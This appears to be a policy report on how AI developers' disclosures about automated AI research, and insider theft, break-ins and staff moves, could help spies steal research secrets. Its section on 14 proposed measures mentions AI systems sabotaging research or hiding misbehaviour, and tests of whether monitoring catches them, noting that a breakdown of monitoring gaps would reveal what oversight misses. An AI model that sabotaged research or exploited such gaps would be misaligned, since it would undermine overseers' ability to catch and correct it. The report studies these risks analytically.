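# Espionage Risk from Disclosing Progress in Automated AI Research

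## What AI developers disclose about automated research, and how it could help a spy

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now give a large share of this work to their own models. Both have published figures during 2026 on the size of that share and how much it speeds up the work. Outside researchers and policymakers want such figures to judge the pace of research, because AI that helps build better AI could make progress hard to follow and harder to control. Foreign intelligence services and rival companies can read the same figures, which may help a spy decide what to steal.

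A thief who gets inside an AI developer might take the trained model or the knowledge that went into it. A trained model is stored as model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A research secret is an unpublished method, result or know-how that improves AI systems. It may be as brief as a formula, a recipe for mixing training data, or the knowledge that a promising idea fails. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "software advances" for improvements in data, algorithms, code and research processes. Its examples include training that gets more out of the same chips, better synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate) and better training environments (the settings in which a model practises tasks).

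A stolen method keeps its value for longer than stolen weights. The weights give the thief one model, which newer ones will overtake, while the method usually works on other people's computers and on future models. In a hypothetical example, a developer pays to test 200 ideas and finds one that cuts the computing cost of a training run by a fifth. A rival who obtains a good description of that idea gets the same saving on every later run without paying for any of the tests.

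Training and testing frontier AI systems takes data centres full of chips, so mostly large companies and states could make full use of a stolen method. Some methods also depend on surrounding code and working habits that a thief would have to rebuild. Once the chips, code and working habits are in place, there is little delay. Chan and colleagues observe that developers can put improved AI systems back to work in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A thief with enough chips would have the same short cycle, and if the stolen method automated research, the thief's later research would also go faster.

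### What the two companies have published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls that multiple "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

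Other results in the same piece are more striking and harder to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It also tested the models' judgement at 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best model's proposed next step to the human's 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

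OpenAI followed on 6 September with *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor, and a workday is eight hours. OpenAI counted running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful, so the figure does not support Kahn's (2026) description, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, of more than three days of research output per human day. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means an AI system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take an experienced human several days. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the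 successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The post goes into resources as well. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was consuming more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research and found growth in every category, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. It even described a week's shift in computing power. On 7 August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. (In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks and learns from how well the attempts turn out.)

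On 17 September Anthropic added a prototype R&D Automation Index, which grades research on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research.

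Strictly speaking, a speed-up figure is a developer's estimate of how much faster AI makes its research as a whole, and none of these numbers is such an estimate. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so tripling each researcher's output does not triple a company's research speed. In July METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a guess that overall research speed would double only when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. In August Anthropic estimated that AI had made its own research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

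METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its report of 5 November, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at close to twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain. Employees estimated speedups as high as 12 times for their individual work, but METR gave those estimates very little weight. After also reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

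Readers of the November report have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The blogger thezvi complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included the analysis of what might slow further progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

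By contrast, for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, they had withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions. That report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. The November study was about what makes research faster, a question that is hard to answer fully without describing research secrets.

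### Who wants more, and why

Calls for fuller reporting come from both inside and outside the industry. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, propose that policymakers consider mandatory, standardised reports to governments and third-party auditors, since existing reporting laws cover internal use poorly or specify no indicators. They want to detect early any "intelligence explosion", in which automated research compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether one can happen depends partly on whether added research effort produces enough progress to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. To estimate that, they need to know how companies divide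 research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. OpenAI goes further by arguing that companies should have to track their progress publicly, though it says it will balance openness against "the need to protect security and proprietary information". Anthropic has urged other leading developers to publish measurements like its own, according to Yeni Safak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*.

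### How a disclosure can help a spy

A spy here is anyone who tries to obtain a developer's research secrets against its will, for example by recruiting an employee or breaking into its computers. A disclosure can reveal the secret itself, show which secret is worth stealing, show which people or systems to target, or confirm that stolen material works. A precaution against one of these may not protect against another.

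If a developer publishes a method in enough detail for a competent team to copy it, the secret is lost that day without any spying, and no later security measure can undo the loss. This was the core of McCandlish's worry about a roadmap. The danger lies in prose, especially in sentences that explain why a number went up. Bare numbers are rarely dangerous. Nobody can reconstruct a technique from the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, and Anthropic published its 52-fold speed-up without the rewritten code that produced it.

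Intelligence services have limited staff and access, and a large AI developer has more projects than any of them could follow. Knowing which secret is worth stealing therefore saves them effort. A disclosure helps with this when it links a gain to a cause. For example, METR found that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from AI, not from faster growth in training compute, which suggests that a spy should look at how the company runs its agents before looking at the size of its training runs. This helps only a little, because it still leaves a lot to search and Anthropic had already advertised its use of agents in June. A ranking of individual techniques by their contribution would narrow the search to a few documents.

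A spy who knows what to look for still has to reach it, and a disclosure might help by naming the team that did the work, giving its size, or identifying the system that holds the results. Mint reports that Anthropic built its index from internal work records, including Slack messages. An intruder could infer that those records describe research tasks in enough detail for someone to grade them, though most professional intruders would already have assumed so. METR was more careful in one part of its November report, which gave the months in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models but called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's understanding that the company uses different codenames internally, so searching Anthropic's files for "Model 3" would probably turn up nothing useful.

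Confirmation helps only someone who already holds stolen material, which is a real possibility because theft of AI trade secrets has already led to prosecutions in the United States. Such a person cannot easily tell whether a stolen document describes a method the developer still uses or one it has abandoned. Full-scale testing is expensive, and smaller tests can mislead. Chan and colleagues note that experiments with little computing power may be weak evidence of what works at frontier scale. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's agents worked on the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a measured performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but Anthropic reported that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". That caveat could save a thief holding the agents' notes a costly attempt to use them at scale,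 whereas a report of success at full scale would have encouraged the attempt. Disclosing failures, which every honest report must do, therefore also has some value to a spy.

### An invented quarterly report

Real disclosures are scattered across posts and measure different things, so the choices are easier to compare in a single made-up example. In it, a large AI developer plans to issue the following report every three months. All of the figures are invented.

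| Item | Content of the invented report |
|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI | AI leads 30% of research tasks |
| Speed-up figure | Research runs 1.5 times faster because of AI |
| Research compute | Pre-training 25%, reinforcement learning 35%, experiments 25%, internal agents 15% |
| Team | A team of 12 automates the choice of experiments |
| Technique | One paragraph names the technique that saved the most researcher time |

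As Anthropic defines it, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. A speed-up of 1.5 means that work that would have taken three months without AI takes two. The compute line is part of a compute allocation, which is how a developer divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers. The invented company leaves out customers and divides only the computing power it uses for research. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Experiments are the smaller runs researchers use to try out ideas, and internal agents are the AI systems that do research work for the company's own staff.

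Some of these items would help a spy more than others. The share led by AI and the speed-up figure contain no method, though they may indicate that the company has methods worth having. The compute line shows which areas of research the company prioritizes. The team line points to 12 people who probably know how the company automates a task that most developers still leave to humans. The paragraph on the technique could help even if it gave only a name, because an outsider would know what to look for and someone with stolen notes on that technique would know they were worth using. A few sentences of explanation might give the method away. A spy would also combine the items. If the team of 12 developed the technique and it belongs to reinforcement learning, the largest item in the compute split, a spy could use three entries that look harmless separately to identify a secret, infer that it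 may be important and find the people who know it.

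## How AI research secrets leak when nothing is disclosed

A disclosure can harm a developer only by giving a spy something they could not easily get otherwise. A review of the invented quarterly report therefore starts with baseline leakage, the research secrets that would leak even if the developer published nothing. Secrets leave AI companies through theft by employees, break-ins, staff moving to rivals, papers, conversation, and the products themselves. Most of the public evidence comes from court cases, which cover only thefts that someone noticed and thought they could prove.

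### Insiders

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best documented because it went to trial. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training large models. These secrets concern infrastructure more than training methods, but a rival with plenty of chips could use both kinds.

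According to the 2024 indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for those same data centres and gave him access to confidential information about them. Prosecutors alleged that he got files past the software Google uses to catch confidential data leaving its network by pasting their text into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. They also alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to hide that he was in China.

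Neither of these official accounts mentions any public report by Google. The public documents that appear in the case are Chinese. Ding cited national policies prioritizing AI in presentations to investors, and in late 2023 he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. He could have learned from such policies what would sell. He may have started collecting before anyone offered to pay him. The indictment dates his first upload to 21 May 2022 and emails about a job offer from a Chinese start-up to around 13 June. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, from March 2024, instead placed the start of the thefts in 2021, after the offer.

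In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts on which he had been convicted, because the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The order, as summarised in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), noted that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports, and Hess (2026),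 in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five Chinese entities on the list. The case shows that an employee could copy secrets for almost a year to start his own business. It is weak evidence of an operation directed from Beijing, although people often cite it as an example of one.

The other criminal case is still open. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Staff used the room for meetings on technical research, product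 plans and partnerships. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, but the FBI identified it as a thumb-sized hobbyist circuit board that its maker sells for $14, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*.

Alfozan allegedly found his targets with the company's own tools. Tom's Hardware reports that he used a productivity tool to look up offices, meeting rooms, calendars, meetings with outside partners and executives' whereabouts. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to identify the officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. None of the reported allegations involves a public report. OpenAI did publish its figures on research acceleration in September, the month prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings, but an engineer who could search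 executives' calendars did not need them. If the invented developer gives its staff a similar tool, a dishonest employee can find the team of 12 whether or not the quarterly report mentions it.

Prosecutors' account of Alfozan's motive has shifted. In October they cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. Their filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. A later filing alleged that he had used AI to make transcripts of the recordings, sorted them by date and uploaded some of the audio to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. But in mid-November prosecutors told the court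 they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices and had found trade-secret material on his computer. This does not prove theft, because an engineer might have such material for legitimate reasons. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

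OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover what people said in the conference room. If the allegations are true, he was after those conversations, and research secrets can leak through them without anyone opening a protected file.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September, made a much broader claim. He told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies and, when pressed, said he was "90% sure". NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* presents this as a revelation but reports no evidence for it. Readers cannot tell whether Coxon's confidence rests on something he saw or on a general view of how easy infiltration would be. The claim is plausible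 because both companies are obvious targets, but it is unproven. Coxon also said that AI laboratories vet their staff far less than defence contractors do. A developer can check whether this is true of its own vetting, and the answer would be more useful to a review than Coxon's estimate.

### Wide access and break-ins

The more each employee can read, the more a spy can gain from one employee or one stolen password. At OpenAI, employees could apparently read a great deal. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in an investigation carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. They said anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting site,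 and in Slack, its workplace chat system. Some staff had raised security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five sources say the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. One person said that in August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving security. The sources are anonymous and some of what they describe is in the past, so the report is better evidence of how OpenAI worked for several years than of what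 an employee can open today. But a method that many employees could read in 2024 may still be useful to anyone who copied it then.

The shared repository used to be so dense and complicated that an intruder could get lost in it, which gave it accidental protection. Reuters points out that AI agents can now sift through that much material. Automated research may make this worse, because agents that write code and run experiments also tend to log what they tried and what happened. Those logs may hold thousands of searchable records of why ideas failed, which human researchers might never have written down.

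Outsiders have broken into AI labs several times. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model; OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, had written an internal memo that year called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he shared it with some board members after the break-in. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. The firm says they then reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked them for reporting the breach and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

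Anthropic also had an intrusion in late October. A start-up called Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked the company and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the data accessed included some business contact details and a set of basic user account records, but did not say that it included nothing else, so both accounts could be true. If Cathedral's version is right, the intruders reached the same kind of record that Anthropic uses to build its R&D Automation Index, and a spy would learn far more about Anthropic's research from those messages than from the published 26%.

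Hacktron and Cathedral announced their break-ins, which a foreign intelligence service would not do. The break-ins therefore show what small teams can do with modern AI tools, but not how often anyone does it in secret. Gregory Allen, a former official at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Axios in 2024 that even organisations that took the problem seriously were "still being successfully hacked and exploited".

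### Staff who change employer

Most knowledge that moves between AI companies probably moves legally, in the heads of people who change jobs. California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Departing researchers must not take files or use their old employer's trade secrets, but they cannot choose to forget which experiments failed. Coxon went directly from OpenAI to Anthropic, and many others have moved between the two companies, without anyone accusing them of theft.

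The dispute between Elon Musk's xAI and its former engineer Xuechen Li shows how hard the line is to enforce. Li joined xAI in 2024 and helped develop its model Grok. He later received a job offer from OpenAI and sold xAI shares worth millions of dollars, though he says he sold them before the offer. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. As in Ding's case, the alleged thief had worked on the technology and did not need a public report to find it. xAI's claims are allegations in a civil suit, which would not produce a criminal conviction even if it succeeded.

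In a separate suit, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets through Li and other recruits. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. Cumhuriyet's *xAI'nin OpenAI'ye açtığı ticari sır davası reddedildi* quotes her finding that the complaint identified no misconduct by OpenAI itself and attributed everything to eight former employees who had moved there at about the same time. On 15 June she dismissed the amended version and did not let xAI try again (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had still not plausibly claimed that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the former employees.

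That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct. It did not decide whether Li took anything, and it does not rule out that some of xAI's know-how reached OpenAI. Eight engineers who join a rival at about the same time bring their experience with them, and their new employer can benefit from it without asking for a document. The old employer usually sees only that the rival has improved. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees, days after Apple had filed its own trade-secrets suit against OpenAI. Lawsuits like these may discourage people from copying files, but they do little to prevent the spread of knowledge that engineers carry in memory.

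### Papers, conversation and released models

Machine learning grew out of universities, where researchers publish their findings and discuss them freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture inside the company, partly because it attracts staff and partly because open discussion leads to new ideas. Reuters found that some OpenAI employees now worry about this openness. Researchers also meet at conferences, share houses and have friends at other laboratories. A remark at dinner that an approach "stopped working at scale" may sound harmless, but it can save the listener's company an expensive experiment. This kind of leak does not appear in court files, and the speaker may not realise it happened.

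A released product reveals information even when its developer explains nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but kept most of the method secret. The release still showed every competitor that the approach worked and roughly what the result looked like, which is often enough for a strong team to develop its own method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar reasoning model, along with a paper describing its training method, which the remaining competitors could then follow.

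A rival can also train its own model on a released model's answers, a technique called distillation. The rival sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the replies. It needs only accounts with access to the product. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to their models. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without revealing how the developer produced them, so the research secret itself does not leak. The developer still loses part of the secret's value because the rival gets some of the benefit. If the model is good at writing and testing research code, the copy may also speed up the rival's research.

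None of this gives an outsider much of what is in the invented quarterly report. A released model does not show how many people work on automating the choice of experiments or how a developer divides its research compute. Papers, gossip and distillation mostly reveal techniques and capabilities. Facts about organisation leak mainly through people and break-ins, so a state with an informant inside the company may already know them while a small rival does not.

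### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Most of the detailed security advice for AI developers is about protecting the trained model. The best-known standard, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
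|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

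The requirements become stricter with each level. RAND recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access the weights, harden the software staff use to run the model, and run a programme against insider threats. The highest levels require much stronger isolation from outside networks. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

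Ding was an insider with a laptop and a cloud account, and Alfozan allegedly used a $14 circuit board. Both belong at level 3, far below what RAND expects of a state that makes an AI company a priority. The known cases are therefore little evidence of how well a developer would resist such a state, though they show that much weaker attackers have copied or recorded a lot.

Even a developer that reached a high security level for its weights could lose its methods. A model made up of a trillion one-byte numbers takes up a terabyte, and a thief who can send out one megabyte per second without attracting attention would need more than 11 days to copy it. A security team can limit the connection further, watch for unusual traffic, or store the weights on machines from which nobody can download them. By contrast, a two-page description of a training method is a few thousand bytes. It fits in an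 email or a photograph, and a researcher who understands it can explain it in a conversation or write it down at home. Software built to spot confidential files failed to catch Ding's notes, and it cannot inspect what an employee remembers.

Researchers also need the methods for their work, whereas most of them can use a model through a controlled interface without access to its weights. Locking up the weights therefore slows research relatively little, but if a company hides experimental results from its own staff, they repeat each other's failures and miss connections between projects. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. This is one former employee's view, but the trade-off is real. A company could restrict its few most valuable methods to small groups and leave the rest open to all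 its researchers, though it would first have to know which methods those are. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, similarly advised AI companies in 2024 to start with an inventory of their proprietary data and who has access to it.

Once a method has leaked, a thief who already has the chips can use it quickly. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that AI innovations are code and "can be repurposed pretty rapidly".

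### The gap between leaders and followers

How closely competitors follow the leaders is at best a rough guide to leakage. Epoch AI, which compares models using an index built from many benchmarks, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to eight months behind closed ones. These estimates compare different groups and predate the model releases of spring and summer 2026, so either gap may have changed since.

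A short gap between the leader and its followers could mean that the followers steal a lot, or that they read papers, hire well, distil released models or have good ideas of their own. A long gap does not prove that secrets are safe. Suppose two companies are both seven months behind the leader. One has stolen all the leader's methods but has too few chips to use them fully, while the other has plenty of chips and has stolen nothing. Baseline leakage is near total in the first case and zero in the second, even though the two companies' models score the same on every benchmark.

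The estimates also compare only released models. The leaders keep stronger ones for internal use, as METR's November report on Anthropic's three unreleased models shows, so the real gap may be larger than the public one. A stolen method takes time to appear in a product. A rival that copied a technique in September might train with it over the winter and release the result in spring. By then, the leader may have published the idea or several other laboratories may have found it.

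There are only forecasts of what share of the leader's methods rivals obtain without permission. The hypothetical developer can get a better idea of its own exposure from its records. For the technique in its quarterly report, it can count how many employees have access to the documents that describe it and how many people who understood it have left for competitors. It can also check whether an internal AI tool will explain the technique to anyone who asks. If 2,000 people have had access to the description and 40 of them now work elsewhere, the developer has good reason to doubt that the technique is still secret, even if no rival has released anything like it. A paragraph in a public report could be the first real leak if only the team of 12 knows how the technique works and nobody has left.

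## What technique descriptions and speed-up figures reveal

When only a small team understands a technique, how much outsiders learn about it depends on the wording of public reports. A developer could say that AI sped up its research, say that AI sped up its choice of experiments, or explain how the AI chooses them. All three might describe the same achievement, but only the explanation would reveal the method.

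### Fourteen measures and their ratings

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of automated research and rate how sensitive each would be if a company reported it. (The paper is separate from the one on intelligence explosions by Chan, Winter and colleagues.)

| Sensitivity | Measures | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Low | AI scores on research tasks; staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Companies may hide weak scores; survey answers are subjective |
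| Low to moderate | Comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage by AI; misalignment tests; gains in computing efficiency; how researchers spend their time | Weaker marketing, bad publicity, standing against rivals |
| Moderate | Computing as a share of research spending | Basic structure of spending |
| Moderate to high | Defects in AI-produced work; AI subversion incidents; headcount and performance of researchers; AI permission lists | Loss of public confidence, research strategy, security weaknesses |
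| High | AI use in high-stakes decisions; distribution of computing power | Internal strategy and resources |

Misalignment tests check whether an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A subversion incident is a real case of an AI system undermining the research it works on, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its misbehaviour.

The ratings are the authors' judgements, each supported by a few sentences of reasoning, mostly about competition and embarrassment. A company might not want to publish evidence that people working with AI do better than AI alone, because that would undercut its advertising for autonomous agents. If AI alone did better, the result might make people worry about unemployment. Published salaries could make things awkward between colleagues. An intelligence service deciding what to steal would care little about advertising or public fears.

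In a rating made for espionage, comparisons between people and AI and most misalignment scores would therefore drop to low, while the oversight tests would move up. In these tests, staff instruct an AI system to sabotage research and count how often the company's monitoring catches it. Chan and colleagues rate this measure low to moderate but add that a breakdown revealing specific weaknesses would be more sensitive. Such a breakdown might be the most useful item in the table to an intruder, because it shows what the monitoring misses.

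Staff surveys deserve more caution than their low rating suggests. An average of subjective answers is harmless, but the proposed surveys would also cover separate types of task, compare teams such as safety and pre-training, and invite open-ended answers. A comparison of teams shows where the gains are, and a researcher may name the tool responsible in an open-ended answer. One suggested question is how much faster staff expect AI progress to become over the next six months because of AI tools. If the answers jumped from one quarter to the next, an outsider could reasonably infer that staff had seen something the company had not yet released.

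The use of AI in high-stakes decisions would keep its high rating. Chan and colleagues worry that disclosing it would expose a company's strategy. Disclosure would also point a spy to valuable files, since an AI system that drafts the case for a large training run must have read the plans for it. Evaluation scores would keep their low rating, because anyone can test a released model, and an unreleased model's scores show how far ahead a company is but not how it got there. Compute and headcount measures bear on strategy and recruitment, and need separate treatment.

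### Three levels of detail

The same measure can be harmless as a single number but revealing when broken down, so a rating for the whole measure is only a starting point. A reviewer can sort almost any sentence about automated research by whether it discloses that research is faster, which part is faster, or which method made it faster.

Anthropic's index is mostly about overall progress. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the 26% of research that Claude leads and Anthropic's figure that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. A spy learns from the 90% figure that Anthropic uses AI nearly everywhere, which does not narrow down where in the company to search.

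OpenAI has broken down its use of agents by type of research task, but the categories are broad. "Monitoring of training runs" covers work that every large developer does, so a spy gains little from learning that agents do more of it. A narrower category could identify a specific project. If a developer reported a separate speed-up for "choice of reinforcement learning experiments" and only one team worked on that, the category would identify that team.

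Speakers often move from one level to the next in an anecdote without noticing. CSET marks researchers' qualitative impressions as especially valuable and easy to collect, but they are hard to publish safely because people tell stories by explaining how they did something. In CSET's workshop report, for example, an employee of an unnamed frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models. That description reveals an area of research, a way of using AI in it and a rough scale, which would give a spy a reasonable place to start if the company were named.

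Reporting a figure regularly can reveal more than reporting it once. Suppose the invented developer reports a speed-up of 1.5 for three quarters in a row and then 2.2 in the next. Even without an explanation, outsiders now know roughly when something important happened. A spy with stolen files can go straight to those written shortly before the jump, and a spy without any can check what else changed at the company around that time.

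The delay before publication gives less protection than it seems to. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their measures are lagging, meaning they record automation that has already happened. This is a serious weakness for a government that wants early warning, but it matters much less to a thief, because the method behind last year's gain probably still works this year.

Vague definitions give some protection. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may define task categories differently, which would make comparisons misleading. This would also make it harder for a spy to tell which of two companies has the better methods. Standard definitions would therefore help spies as well as policymakers, though they would help spies only slightly with a company-wide figure and more with a detailed breakdown.

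### How narrowing the search raises the risk

Naming a part of the research can greatly increase the risk of theft even when the report describes no method. Suppose a developer runs 40 research projects and exactly one has produced a secret worth stealing. A foreign service has enough people and access to target four. If it has no idea which project matters, it has a 10% chance of targeting the right one. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, its overall chance of getting the secret is 3%.

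Now the developer reports in one sentence that its largest gain came from reinforcement learning, and the service knows that eight of the 40 projects are in that area. Four attempts among those eight projects have a 50% chance of including the right one. The chance of theft rises fivefold, to 50% of 30%, or 15%.

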